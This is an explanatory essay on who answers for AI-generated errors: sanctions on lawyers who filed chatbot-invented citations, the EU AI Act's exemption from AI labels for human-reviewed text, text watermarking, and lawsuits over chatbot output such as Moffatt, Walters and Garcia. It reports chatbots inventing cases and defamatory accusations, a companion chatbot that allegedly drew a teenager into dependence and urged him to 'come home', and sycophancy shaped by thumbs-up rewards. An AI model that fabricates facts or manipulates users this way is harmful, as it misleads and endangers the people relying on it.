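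Many people often work on a single court filing, and judges in 2026 had to decide how to divide the blame for invented citations. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in February that all five lawyers for one side had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. The ruling is consistent with Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands, since none of the five could escape responsibility by pointing out that the other four might have checked. The court considered punishment separately and released one of the five from further sanctions.

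In November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in a brief, Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to the court whom lawyers from another state usually need to sponsor them and share responsibility for the filings. He had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him.

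The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reached a similar result, though the facts were less favourable to local counsel. The local lawyer had sworn to remain responsible for a New York lawyer's filings, and both lawyers signed the brief. The court fined only the New York lawyer, who had drafted it.

Both courts avoided making local counsel one of Elish's moral crumple zones, where people are punished for work they barely controlled. But local counsel does control whether to sign. A lawyer who expects no fine for approving a brief that arrived an hour before the deadline has less reason to refuse, so the second signature adds little checking. The Delaware lawyer still faced a consequence, since a finding of misconduct can damage a career even without a fine.

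The European Court of Human Rights imposed a much heavier penalty. On 13 November 2026, its president barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone before the court for two years, the court announced in *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026). She had used AI to draft written observations that cited non-existent cases, fictitious paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. She called these "inaccuracies" and said she had not sufficiently checked all the cases. The judges considered that an understatement, because she had not checked some references at all and a quick search of the court's free database would have exposed many of the errors.

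That ban applies to only one of the applicants' two representatives, the lawyer who submitted the observations. Before deciding, the court invited comments from her, the Romanian government and two bar associations. The judges counted the time spent on verification and correspondence as part of the harm because it kept them from the court's real work.

### A correction that kept the errors

*Kevin Leiske v. Robert Gregory Kidd*, a business dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, raised the question of who is responsible within a single firm. A lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger had used generative AI to revise a brief. On 27 January 2026, the opposing lawyers reported that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day he admitted that he had not verified the citations before filing, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's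 review. He also filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks around several false statements but kept the statements.

The defendants' lawyers objected again. The opposing lawyer replied that the authorities he cited were real and supported his arguments, and said the defendants' lawyers should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) rejected that argument in her order of 1 July, reasoning that there is nothing to negotiate about false citations. She also held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check citations to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

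Will then ordered sworn statements from the lawyer and the firm. The lawyer had to state who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received, whether any lawyer had read the cited text, and why the false propositions remained after the correction. The firm had to describe its AI policies and training. Most organisations that rely on human review never have to produce such a record.

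The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but decided not to penalise the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Those measures may have helped the firm avoid a sanction, but no one compared the brief with the cited decisions before it was filed.

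Masnick (2026) reports in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them. By contrast, in the patent case *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a lawyer promptly told the court about AI errors in a brief he had filed. Judge Choe-Groves contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata* and imposed no sanction. This leniency is sensible because a lawyer who expects the same punishment either way has little reason to confess.

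### Why real cases are harder to check

The false statements in *Leiske* were hard to spot because the cases existed. The corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. Will explains that *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle. A reader who looked up the citation would find a real Delaware decision about business law, roughly what they expected.

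Deleting the quotation marks made the statement harder to check. Anyone could have searched the decision for the quoted words and found that they were missing. Without the quotation marks, the sentence is the lawyer's paraphrase, so somebody has to read the case and decide whether the description is fair.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese* in *Mata* | Look up the citation and compare the case name |
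| Invented quotation from a real case | The first brief in *Leiske* | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| Real case cited for a false proposition | *Perconti* in *Leiske* | Read the decision |
| Decision that a later court set aside | An overturned precedent | Use a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |

Free Law Project's software checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. Hicks says this verifies only that a case exists, not that it supports the argument. A check must also compare case names, since the citation for *Varghese* leads to a real decision in another case. A missing match doesn't prove that a citation was invented. A database that lacked 2% of genuine citations would wrongly flag one, on average, in an honest brief with 50. Schwartz told himself that *Varghese* might be unpublished, as some decisions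 are, but that did not justify citing a case he had never read.

A language model can go further than a lookup by reading the decision and comparing it with the brief. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan. Such tools can probably catch many false descriptions, but unlike a lookup, they have to interpret the decision and can get it wrong. Specialised legal software has also made mistakes. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a Connecticut lawyer's fabricated citations came from an AI tool built for legal research. In a separate order against the same lawyer, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found AI-generated quotations attributed to decisions that did not contain them.

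A brief with perfect citations can still fail the client. Hicks cites research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments made in earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case can catch these errors. An opponent has no reason to report them, and they would not appear in any database of court decisions.

### What the threat of punishment can secure

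More than three years after *Mata*, every lawyer has had the chance to learn that chatbots invent cases, yet some still cite invented cases in their filings. Making lawyers clearly responsible for what they file does not guarantee that they check it. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases "all things considered", and the 800 or so involving lawyers are few compared with the number of filings lawyers make, but that count includes only the errors somebody caught.

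The chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty both affect whether punishment encourages lawyers to check their citations. Suppose checking a brief properly takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. If an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing an invented case, and somebody notices half of those cases, a $2,500 fine costs the lawyer an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $2,500 = $250 per brief. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check. An order to pay $39,000 raises the average to $3,900, which makes checking much cheaper than skipping it.

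If the error is instead a false description of a real case, and somebody notices only one in ten, even the $39,000 order costs an average of $780 per brief. The odds and the hourly rate are invented, and they leave out professional pride and damage to reputation, which matter a great deal to most lawyers. Still, the example shows how a penalty could persuade lawyers to confirm that their cases exist but not to read them. At a conference in June 2026, a federal judge told Connecticut lawyers to "read the cases", as Law360 reports in *Atty Faces Sanctions Over Fake Quotes In Taco TM Fight*.

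Punishment also comes after the damage. By then the opposing side has paid lawyers to search for decisions that do not exist, the judge has lost time, and, as Castel notes, the client may have been deprived of arguments based on real precedents. Courts do find out about many of these errors, because looking up a citation takes a minute and the opposing lawyers are motivated to do it. An organisation that copied only the signature requirement would know whom to blame for mistakes but would have no opponent looking for them.

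## The EU rule that lets human review replace an AI label

American courts punish lawyers who sign AI-written text without checking it, whereas EU law can exempt publishers from labelling such text if they check it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it, including any review.

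The European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued guidelines on interpreting the article. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) gives their reference in the EU's Official Journal as C/2026/6005, dated 12 November 2026. The conditions and examples here come from the text approved in July, the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). A publisher whose case depends on the exact wording should cite the November publication.

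The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out.

### Which texts need a label

The duty falls on the deployer, which the Commission takes to be whoever decides whether and how to use an AI system. A newspaper that generates articles with a chatbot is a deployer even if it has no technical control over the model. Its journalists and the freelancers working under its control are not separate deployers, so the newspaper cannot pass the duty to them. A platform that only hosts the article is not a deployer. A publisher outside the EU is a deployer if it expects people in the EU to read the text.

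A text counts as published when a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, with or without a paywall. An article on a company's internal network doesn't count. For the rule to apply, the text must also aim to convey knowledge, opinions or facts, and its subject must matter to society, even if only locally. The Commission interprets this broadly. Its examples include a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, a listed company's report to investors and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. Fantasy novels fall outside the rule, as do product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety.

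A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user also falls outside Article 50(4), because nobody else can read it. For the same reason, Article 50(4) would not have required a label on the airline chatbot's refund reply. Article 50(1) requires providers to design such chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, but a customer who knows this still can't tell whether the fare rule the chatbot gives is right.

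### What counts as a review

The Act itself gives little detail about the review. It exempts text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. A publisher could argue from that wording alone that a quick read is enough.

The European Commission sets a higher standard. Under that standard, human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. What knowledge is relevant depends on the subject. A reporter who has covered the town council for years could review an article about its latest vote but might be unable to judge whether a diet helps with a disease.

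The human review must at least include fact-checking. Correcting spelling and grammar does not qualify, and neither does an automated review, an editorial policy that is not applied in practice, or approval by someone who has not engaged with the content. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system reviews and edits a website's articles, and a human editor only checks the grammar.

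The Commission does not say how thorough the fact-checking must be, so it is unclear whether a reviewer has to confirm every figure or only the main claims. Someone who checks an article against its sources but misses a wrong date has still reviewed it, and reviewers miss many of the errors that AI makes. An article without a label can therefore contain errors even when the publisher has followed the rule.

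Editorial control, an alternative to human review, means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, exercises real control over the text and can approve, change or reject it for reasons of substance, including its facts and the reliability of its sources. The definition doesn't mention subject knowledge, which suits a newspaper whose editor oversees many subjects. It is less clear whether the editor must look at each article or can rely on an editorial desk to do so.

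A publisher can also lose the exception after a proper review. If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates the text after editorial sign-off, the Commission treats the result as AI-generated again. It also says that any "substantive" AI intervention at that stage voids the exception, which leaves some doubt about minor changes. Using AI to move a comma presumably wouldn't void it, but using AI to write a new headline probably would, since a headline can change what an article claims. Publishers can avoid the question by making human review the last step.

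Finally, somebody must hold editorial responsibility, whether an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company. EU media law has a similar concept, but the Commission applies it more widely, so a research centre can hold editorial responsibility for its blog. The public should be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily. The wording of Article 50(4) does not require this, but the Commission bases it on public accountability and existing press standards.

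### One council decision, four versions

A town council votes to raise parking charges from €1 to €2 an hour from 1 May, subject to a consultation with residents. The local newspaper gives the minutes to a chatbot, which writes a readable story but gives the start date as 1 March. Under the EU rule, whether the story needs an AI label depends partly on whether a person reviews it before publication.

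| Version | What happens before publication | What readers get | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nothing | The wrong date | Required |
| Spell-checked | An editor corrects two misspelt names | The wrong date, with the names spelt correctly | Required |
| Fact-checked | The council reporter compares each claim with the minutes and corrects the date | An accurate story | Not required if the newspaper holds editorial responsibility and its details are easy to find |
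| Rewritten after approval | AI shortens the fact-checked story for phones and drops the consultation | The right date, but a proposal that sounds final | Required unless someone reviews the new version |

The unreviewed story would need a label even if it were completely accurate, because the exception depends on the review. The fact-checked version would also need one if nobody held editorial responsibility for it.

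Newsrooms are most likely to get the fourth version wrong because they have already reviewed the story, their software shows it as approved, and the shortening may happen automatically. The phone version needs a label even though the original on the website does not. The Commission gives a similar example of an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. However good the original reporting is, the summary needs a label unless it has been reviewed separately.

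### What readers lose and what they gain

Readers of the fact-checked story lose a notice about its origin, but in return a party they can identify has to answer for the text. These are different kinds of information. According to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), which sets out how companies can comply, a label is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

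How much readers gain when human review replaces an AI label depends on the publisher. A local newspaper was legally responsible for its stories long before it used AI, so its readers lose the label and gain little, except perhaps a more careful check. Readers of an anonymous website that posts AI-written articles on EU policy gain more. To drop its labels lawfully, the site would need somebody to check the articles and take responsibility for them, and readers would have somewhere to send complaints.

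The AI Act does not make the responsible party answerable for every error it publishes. An authority can fine the newspaper for omitting a label when it doesn't qualify for the exception, but can't use Article 50(4) to fine it for printing the wrong date after a genuine review. A reader who wants a correction has to rely on the newspaper's own procedures, a press complaints body or other laws. Compensation under EU law has separate conditions.

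The visibility requirements are also stricter for a label than for the responsible party's contact details. A label must be noticeable without searching, and the European Commission does not accept one that appears only in terms of use that people rarely read. But it allows a website to put the contact details in its terms and conditions. When human review replaces the label, readers may therefore have to look for the contact details, whereas they would have seen the label beside the headline.

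Readers also can't tell what a missing label means. A person may have written the story, AI may have written it and a person checked it, or the publisher may be breaking the law. Publishers can remove the doubt with a line such as "Drafted with AI and checked against the minutes by our council reporter", but the exception doesn't require one.

### What records a publisher must keep

The code of practice dates from 10 June 2026, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere.

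To use the exception, signatories without established editorial procedures must adopt a policy on human review or editorial control. Bontcheva and colleagues ask that the policy include the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff assigned to the work. They state that signatories do not have to document individual reviews. Media companies already subject to editorial standards and to regulation or self-regulation can apply their existing procedures.

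The stricter first draft would have required a company relying on the exception to log the human reviewer's identity and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Without such a log, an authority might learn that the newspaper has a responsible publisher and four editors, but not whether any of them opened the parking story.

An investigator could still look for other evidence, such as any earlier drafts stored in the newspaper's publishing software. If they show that the reporter changed 1 March to 1 May before publication, somebody evidently checked the date. But if the chatbot had got the date right, a check would have left the text unchanged, just as a silent approval of a code change looks the same whether or not anyone read the code. The investigator would then have to ask the reporter which documents they consulted, perhaps months later.

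The staffing overview may help an investigator judge whether editors had time to check the articles. If a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and has two editors who each work eight hours, they have an average of 3.2 minutes per article. That doesn't prove that any particular article went unchecked, but it makes it hard to believe that they fact-checked all 300. The investigator could then compare a sample of articles with their sources. One missed error would prove little, but if dozens of articles were contradicted by the first page of their own sources, that would suggest nobody had checked them.

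The code and the guidelines are in some tension. The European Commission says that an editorial policy alone cannot satisfy the exception. It also says that, for signatories of a code assessed as adequate, authorities will concentrate on whether they have carried out the code's measures. For the exception, those measures consist largely of having a policy and staff to apply it. An authority that checked only the paperwork could therefore accept what the Commission says is insufficient, so it would need to examine some articles as well.

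### Who enforces the rule, and the fines

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules and now parts of the AI Act. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the authority for the EU's own institutions. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces Article 50(4) only when the same company provides the underlying model, provides the AI system, and uses that system itself.

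Publishers that do not sign the code have to show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the code and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities can count a signatory's compliance with the code in its favour when they set a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while the limit for a small website with a turnover of €400,000 would be €12,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. Authorities must consider the circumstances, including how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

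A maximum fine of €12,000 is unlikely to deter a publisher that saves several times as much by employing no editors. But the publisher can comply at almost no cost by labelling its articles, so it has a reason to break the law only if labels drive away readers or advertisers. That incentive grows with public distrust of AI-written text.

### The case for the exception

The best argument for the exception is editorial freedom. If publishers had to prove to a public authority that they had reviewed each story, officials would see how newsrooms work, and a detailed record of fact-checking could reveal who had spoken to a reporter. These risks matter most when the story is about the government. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore state that their requirements must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

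Established publishers also have their own standards. A newspaper that prints a false story about a local council may have to publish a correction, answer a complaint or defend a claim in court, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. A second set of rules for AI drafts would add work without necessarily making the stories more accurate.

A universal label could also mislead readers. The fact-checked parking story and the unreviewed one would carry the same "AI" icon, so readers might distrust both equally. Publishers would then have less reason to pay for a review. The exception gives them more reason to pay for one if they expect labels to drive readers away.

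### The case against it

Readers may have good reasons to care about a text's origin even if every sentence is true. They may want to know whether a reporter attended a council meeting, or whether several local newspapers rely on the same model to decide what matters. Fact-checking mostly tests the claims on the page. If a chatbot worked from minutes that barely mentioned half an hour of residents' objections and left them out, the reporter could confirm every sentence without noticing the omission.

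The publisher also judges its own review and benefits from judging it generously. In the court cases over invented citations, opposing lawyers had a strong incentive to look for mistakes, but nobody has a comparable incentive to examine an ordinary story about parking. Without a label, readers don't know that AI drafted it.

The arguments for omitting the label are stronger than those for omitting a record of the review. A newspaper could privately log who approved which version and when. This would take seconds and reveal no sources, and an authority would need to see the log only during an investigation. A hurried editor could fill it in without reading the article, so it would not prove that the review was any good, but it would identify someone who could be asked about it. Dropping the log from the first draft saved publishers a little work but removed the most direct evidence that a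 review had happened.

### What watermarks and metadata can show

Technical marks cannot replace that log. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*.

Bontcheva and colleagues generally require two kinds of mark, metadata and a watermark. The metadata is stored inside the file and records whether AI generated or altered the content. It carries a digital signature and normally a timestamp, and providers are encouraged to add the names of the AI system and the company behind it. The watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. Plain text on a web page can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens are exempt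 because their watermarks are too unreliable.

One common way to watermark text is to influence which token the software picks at each step. A secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves, and the software slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens. In unmarked text of n tokens, about n/2 will be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of

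√n / 2

An unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 favoured tokens, give or take 7. If the software picks favoured tokens 65% of the time, a marked text has about 130, more than four standard deviations above that average. Fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would have that many by chance. With only 50 tokens, a marked text has about 32 or 33 favoured tokens, compared with an average of 25 in unmarked text. Roughly one unmarked text in 50 reaches the marked count, which is far too many to justify an accusation. Real systems are more complicated, but they have the same problem with short texts.

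The software adds this pattern while it generates the text, before anyone reviews it. If the council reporter checks every claim and changes only the date, the watermark survives almost intact, and a detector cannot tell the story from the unreviewed version. If somebody replaces half the words without checking any facts, the expected count in 200 tokens falls from 130 to about 115, and the detector may miss the watermark. Detection depends on how much of the AI's wording remains, not on whether anyone checked the facts. A missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text, because it may come from an AI system that adds no watermark.

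Metadata has a similar limitation, since neither the required nor the recommended fields include a reviewer. The timestamp could still help with the fourth version of the parking story. If the newspaper distributes the shortened story as a file whose metadata shows AI generation at 15:10, and its log shows that the reporter approved the text at 14:30, AI changed the text after the reporter approved it. But that comparison requires a record of the approval, which the final code leaves optional.

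### How Article 14 differs

Article 14 of the AI Act also concerns human oversight, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

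Article 50(4) lets a newspaper review a story instead of labelling it as AI-generated. Article 14 requires human oversight even if an employer tells rejected applicants that AI assessed them. It also covers the system's design, including whether the overseer has the information and controls to intervene, whereas Article 50(4) concerns only what happens to a text before publication.

The Act is stricter about records in one high-risk area, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify both people. The first draft of the code would have required something close to this for published text.

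Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start with Article 50 on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A job applicant rejected with the help of AI therefore cannot rely on Article 14 yet, although the Act already covers the newspaper's story about parking charges.

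## Lawsuits over chatbot output that no person reviewed

A chatbot's answer usually goes straight to the user, without a lawyer or editor reviewing it first. If the answer loses someone money, damages a reputation or leads to a death, a court may have to decide whether a company is liable for words that none of its employees read. An airline lost such a case over a refund, OpenAI won one over a false accusation, and the maker of a companion app settled one over a teenager's death.

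### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt, the customer in the refund example, consulted Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt relied on the answer and paid $1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The airline later refused the refund. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

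Air Canada told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it said something untrue or misleading, that it did so negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

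Negligence could have been hard to prove, since Moffatt knew nothing about how the chatbot was built or tested. But Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care, and the tribunal found that it had not. Missing evidence also hurt the airline's other arguments. It relied on a contract without supplying the relevant pages, and it disputed the amount without showing what the bereavement fare was. On the fare, the tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

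Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Nothing in this one shows that the chatbot used generative AI, but the reasoning would apply equally if it had.

### Walters and the invented embezzlement

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT generated a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation, a false statement to someone else that damages a person's reputation.

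OpenAI first argued that a chatbot's output does not count as publication, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The court let the case continue without explaining why, so that question stayed open. In May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, any of which would have been enough to decide the case.

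One reason was that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI's general disclaimers contributed to this, but Riehl had also seen ChatGPT invent things before. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from the period when the foundation filed it. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, this kind of lawsuit has no future. The ruling does not go that far. Someone who had never used a chatbot and saw only a line of small print would be in a different position.

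Walters also failed to show fault. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short, but he had none. He argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability however careful the company had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no expert to rebut this. Goldman points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is difficult because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

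The third reason was that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages. He also could not claim punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, regards the ruling as one of the most significant on the subject, but finds the outcome hard to dispute because the facts were so weak. In England, too, a claimant would struggle to show serious harm if the only reader did not believe the statement. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight once people trust AI more.

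### Defamation claims after Walters

Google's AI Overviews reach many people who did not set out to consult a chatbot, and lawsuits over them look stronger than Walters's. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview included the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have the evidence Walters lacked that people believed the output and that it caused harm.

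James Keene, an author whose work as an FBI operative inspired a television series, alleges that Google's AI repeatedly described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes", but that the judge treated the notice's appearance as a disputed fact. A company that relies on a disclaimer therefore needs a record of what users saw on screen.

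In Delaware, Judge Meghan Adams refused in July 2026 to dismiss a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault. She left the novel questions for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One of them is Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams would not disregard this before the parties had exchanged evidence. But a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, because it can be made up, just as an accusation can. In *Mata*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real and got a false answer.

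A Munich court has gone further than any of these American rulings. Two publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews falsely linked them to scams, and the court held that the summaries are Google's own content and that Google is liable for them (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, describing the errors as specific and narrow.

These rulings do not overturn *Walters*, because the American judges have decided only that the claims deserve a hearing, and the Munich court applied different law. But *Walters* now looks like a decision about one sceptical reader rather than a general protection for developers.

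### Garcia and the companion app

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google after he died by suicide in February 2024.

The facts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) come from Garcia's complaint, which the court had to assume was true at that stage. Sewell talked mainly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and one chatbot asked him not to take a romantic interest in other women. He also used one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A real therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social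 media. In his last exchange with a chatbot, it urged him to come home to it as soon as possible, and he died shortly afterwards.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbots' words as speech, and that product liability law does not apply because the app is a service. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost the whole case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information, as a beer seller had once been allowed to defend the rights of young customers. But the company first had to show that the output was speech, and Conway found that it had only compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining what they had in common. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote that an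 algorithm carries out a human choice if a website's owners write it to remove posts that take a particular position. If they instead ask an AI to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to work out what that means, it is less obvious that a human chose anything. Conway thought the app's output was closer to the second situation and said she was "not prepared" to call it speech at this stage, though she did not rule that it was unprotected.

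Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. The design claims covered the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the decision to give the chatbots human mannerisms. Conway also found it plausible that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which is enough to give them a duty of care.

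Google stayed in the case because of its alleged part in building the app. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety policies. According to the complaint, Google later supplied technology and specialised computing to the founders' new company, though Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway held that Google could be liable as a component maker and for knowingly assisting the company. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

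The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises Conway's discussion of the First Amendment as cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

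Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The ruling on Google is therefore more important than it first seemed, because a family that wins against a bankrupt company has to share what is left with its other creditors, while a supplier like Google can pay in full.

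### Product, service or speech

What a claimant has to prove depends on whether the chatbot is treated as a product or a service. If it is a product, an injured user may have to show only that it was defective and caused the injury. If it is a service, the user normally has to show that the company was careless. If the chatbot's output is protected speech, the First Amendment may block a claim that would otherwise succeed under either theory.

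Conway's approach allows one app to be more than one of these. It works well for an age check, which is separate from what a chatbot says, but less well for features that exist only in the words. She treated human mannerisms as part of the design, yet they consist of text such as "Uhm". Sycophancy raises the same problem. A claimant could call it a design defect because a developer chose the rewards that produced it, as OpenAI did when it gave weight to thumbs-up clicks. The developer could answer that the complaint is really about what the chatbot said. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome may depend on whether the claimant can identify a particular decision, such as a reward or a missing test, and show that a different decision would have prevented the harm.

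A developer whose defence is that no employee chose or saw the chatbot's words will find it harder to defend them as its own expression. It can still argue, as Character Technologies did, that users have a right to receive the words regardless of who or what wrote them.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore generally has to sue the author, not Facebook. The protection does not cover a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

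None of the three decisions settles whether Section 230 covers generative AI. *Moffatt* is Canadian, and the reasoning in *Walters* and *Garcia* does not rest on the statute. The argument for protection is that a model draws on text by other people, and that a summary of web pages does roughly what a search engine's excerpts have always done. The argument against is that the model composes a new sentence, so the company that runs it has at least helped create the information.

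The second argument seems stronger when the AI's statement is false but its source is accurate. Keene alleges that Google's AI attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia, and that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If the article had contained the claim and Google had copied it word for word, Section 230 would probably have protected Google. If the model added the claim, there is no other author to sue. Cases in between are harder, such as when an AI summary combines accurate statements about two people with the same name.

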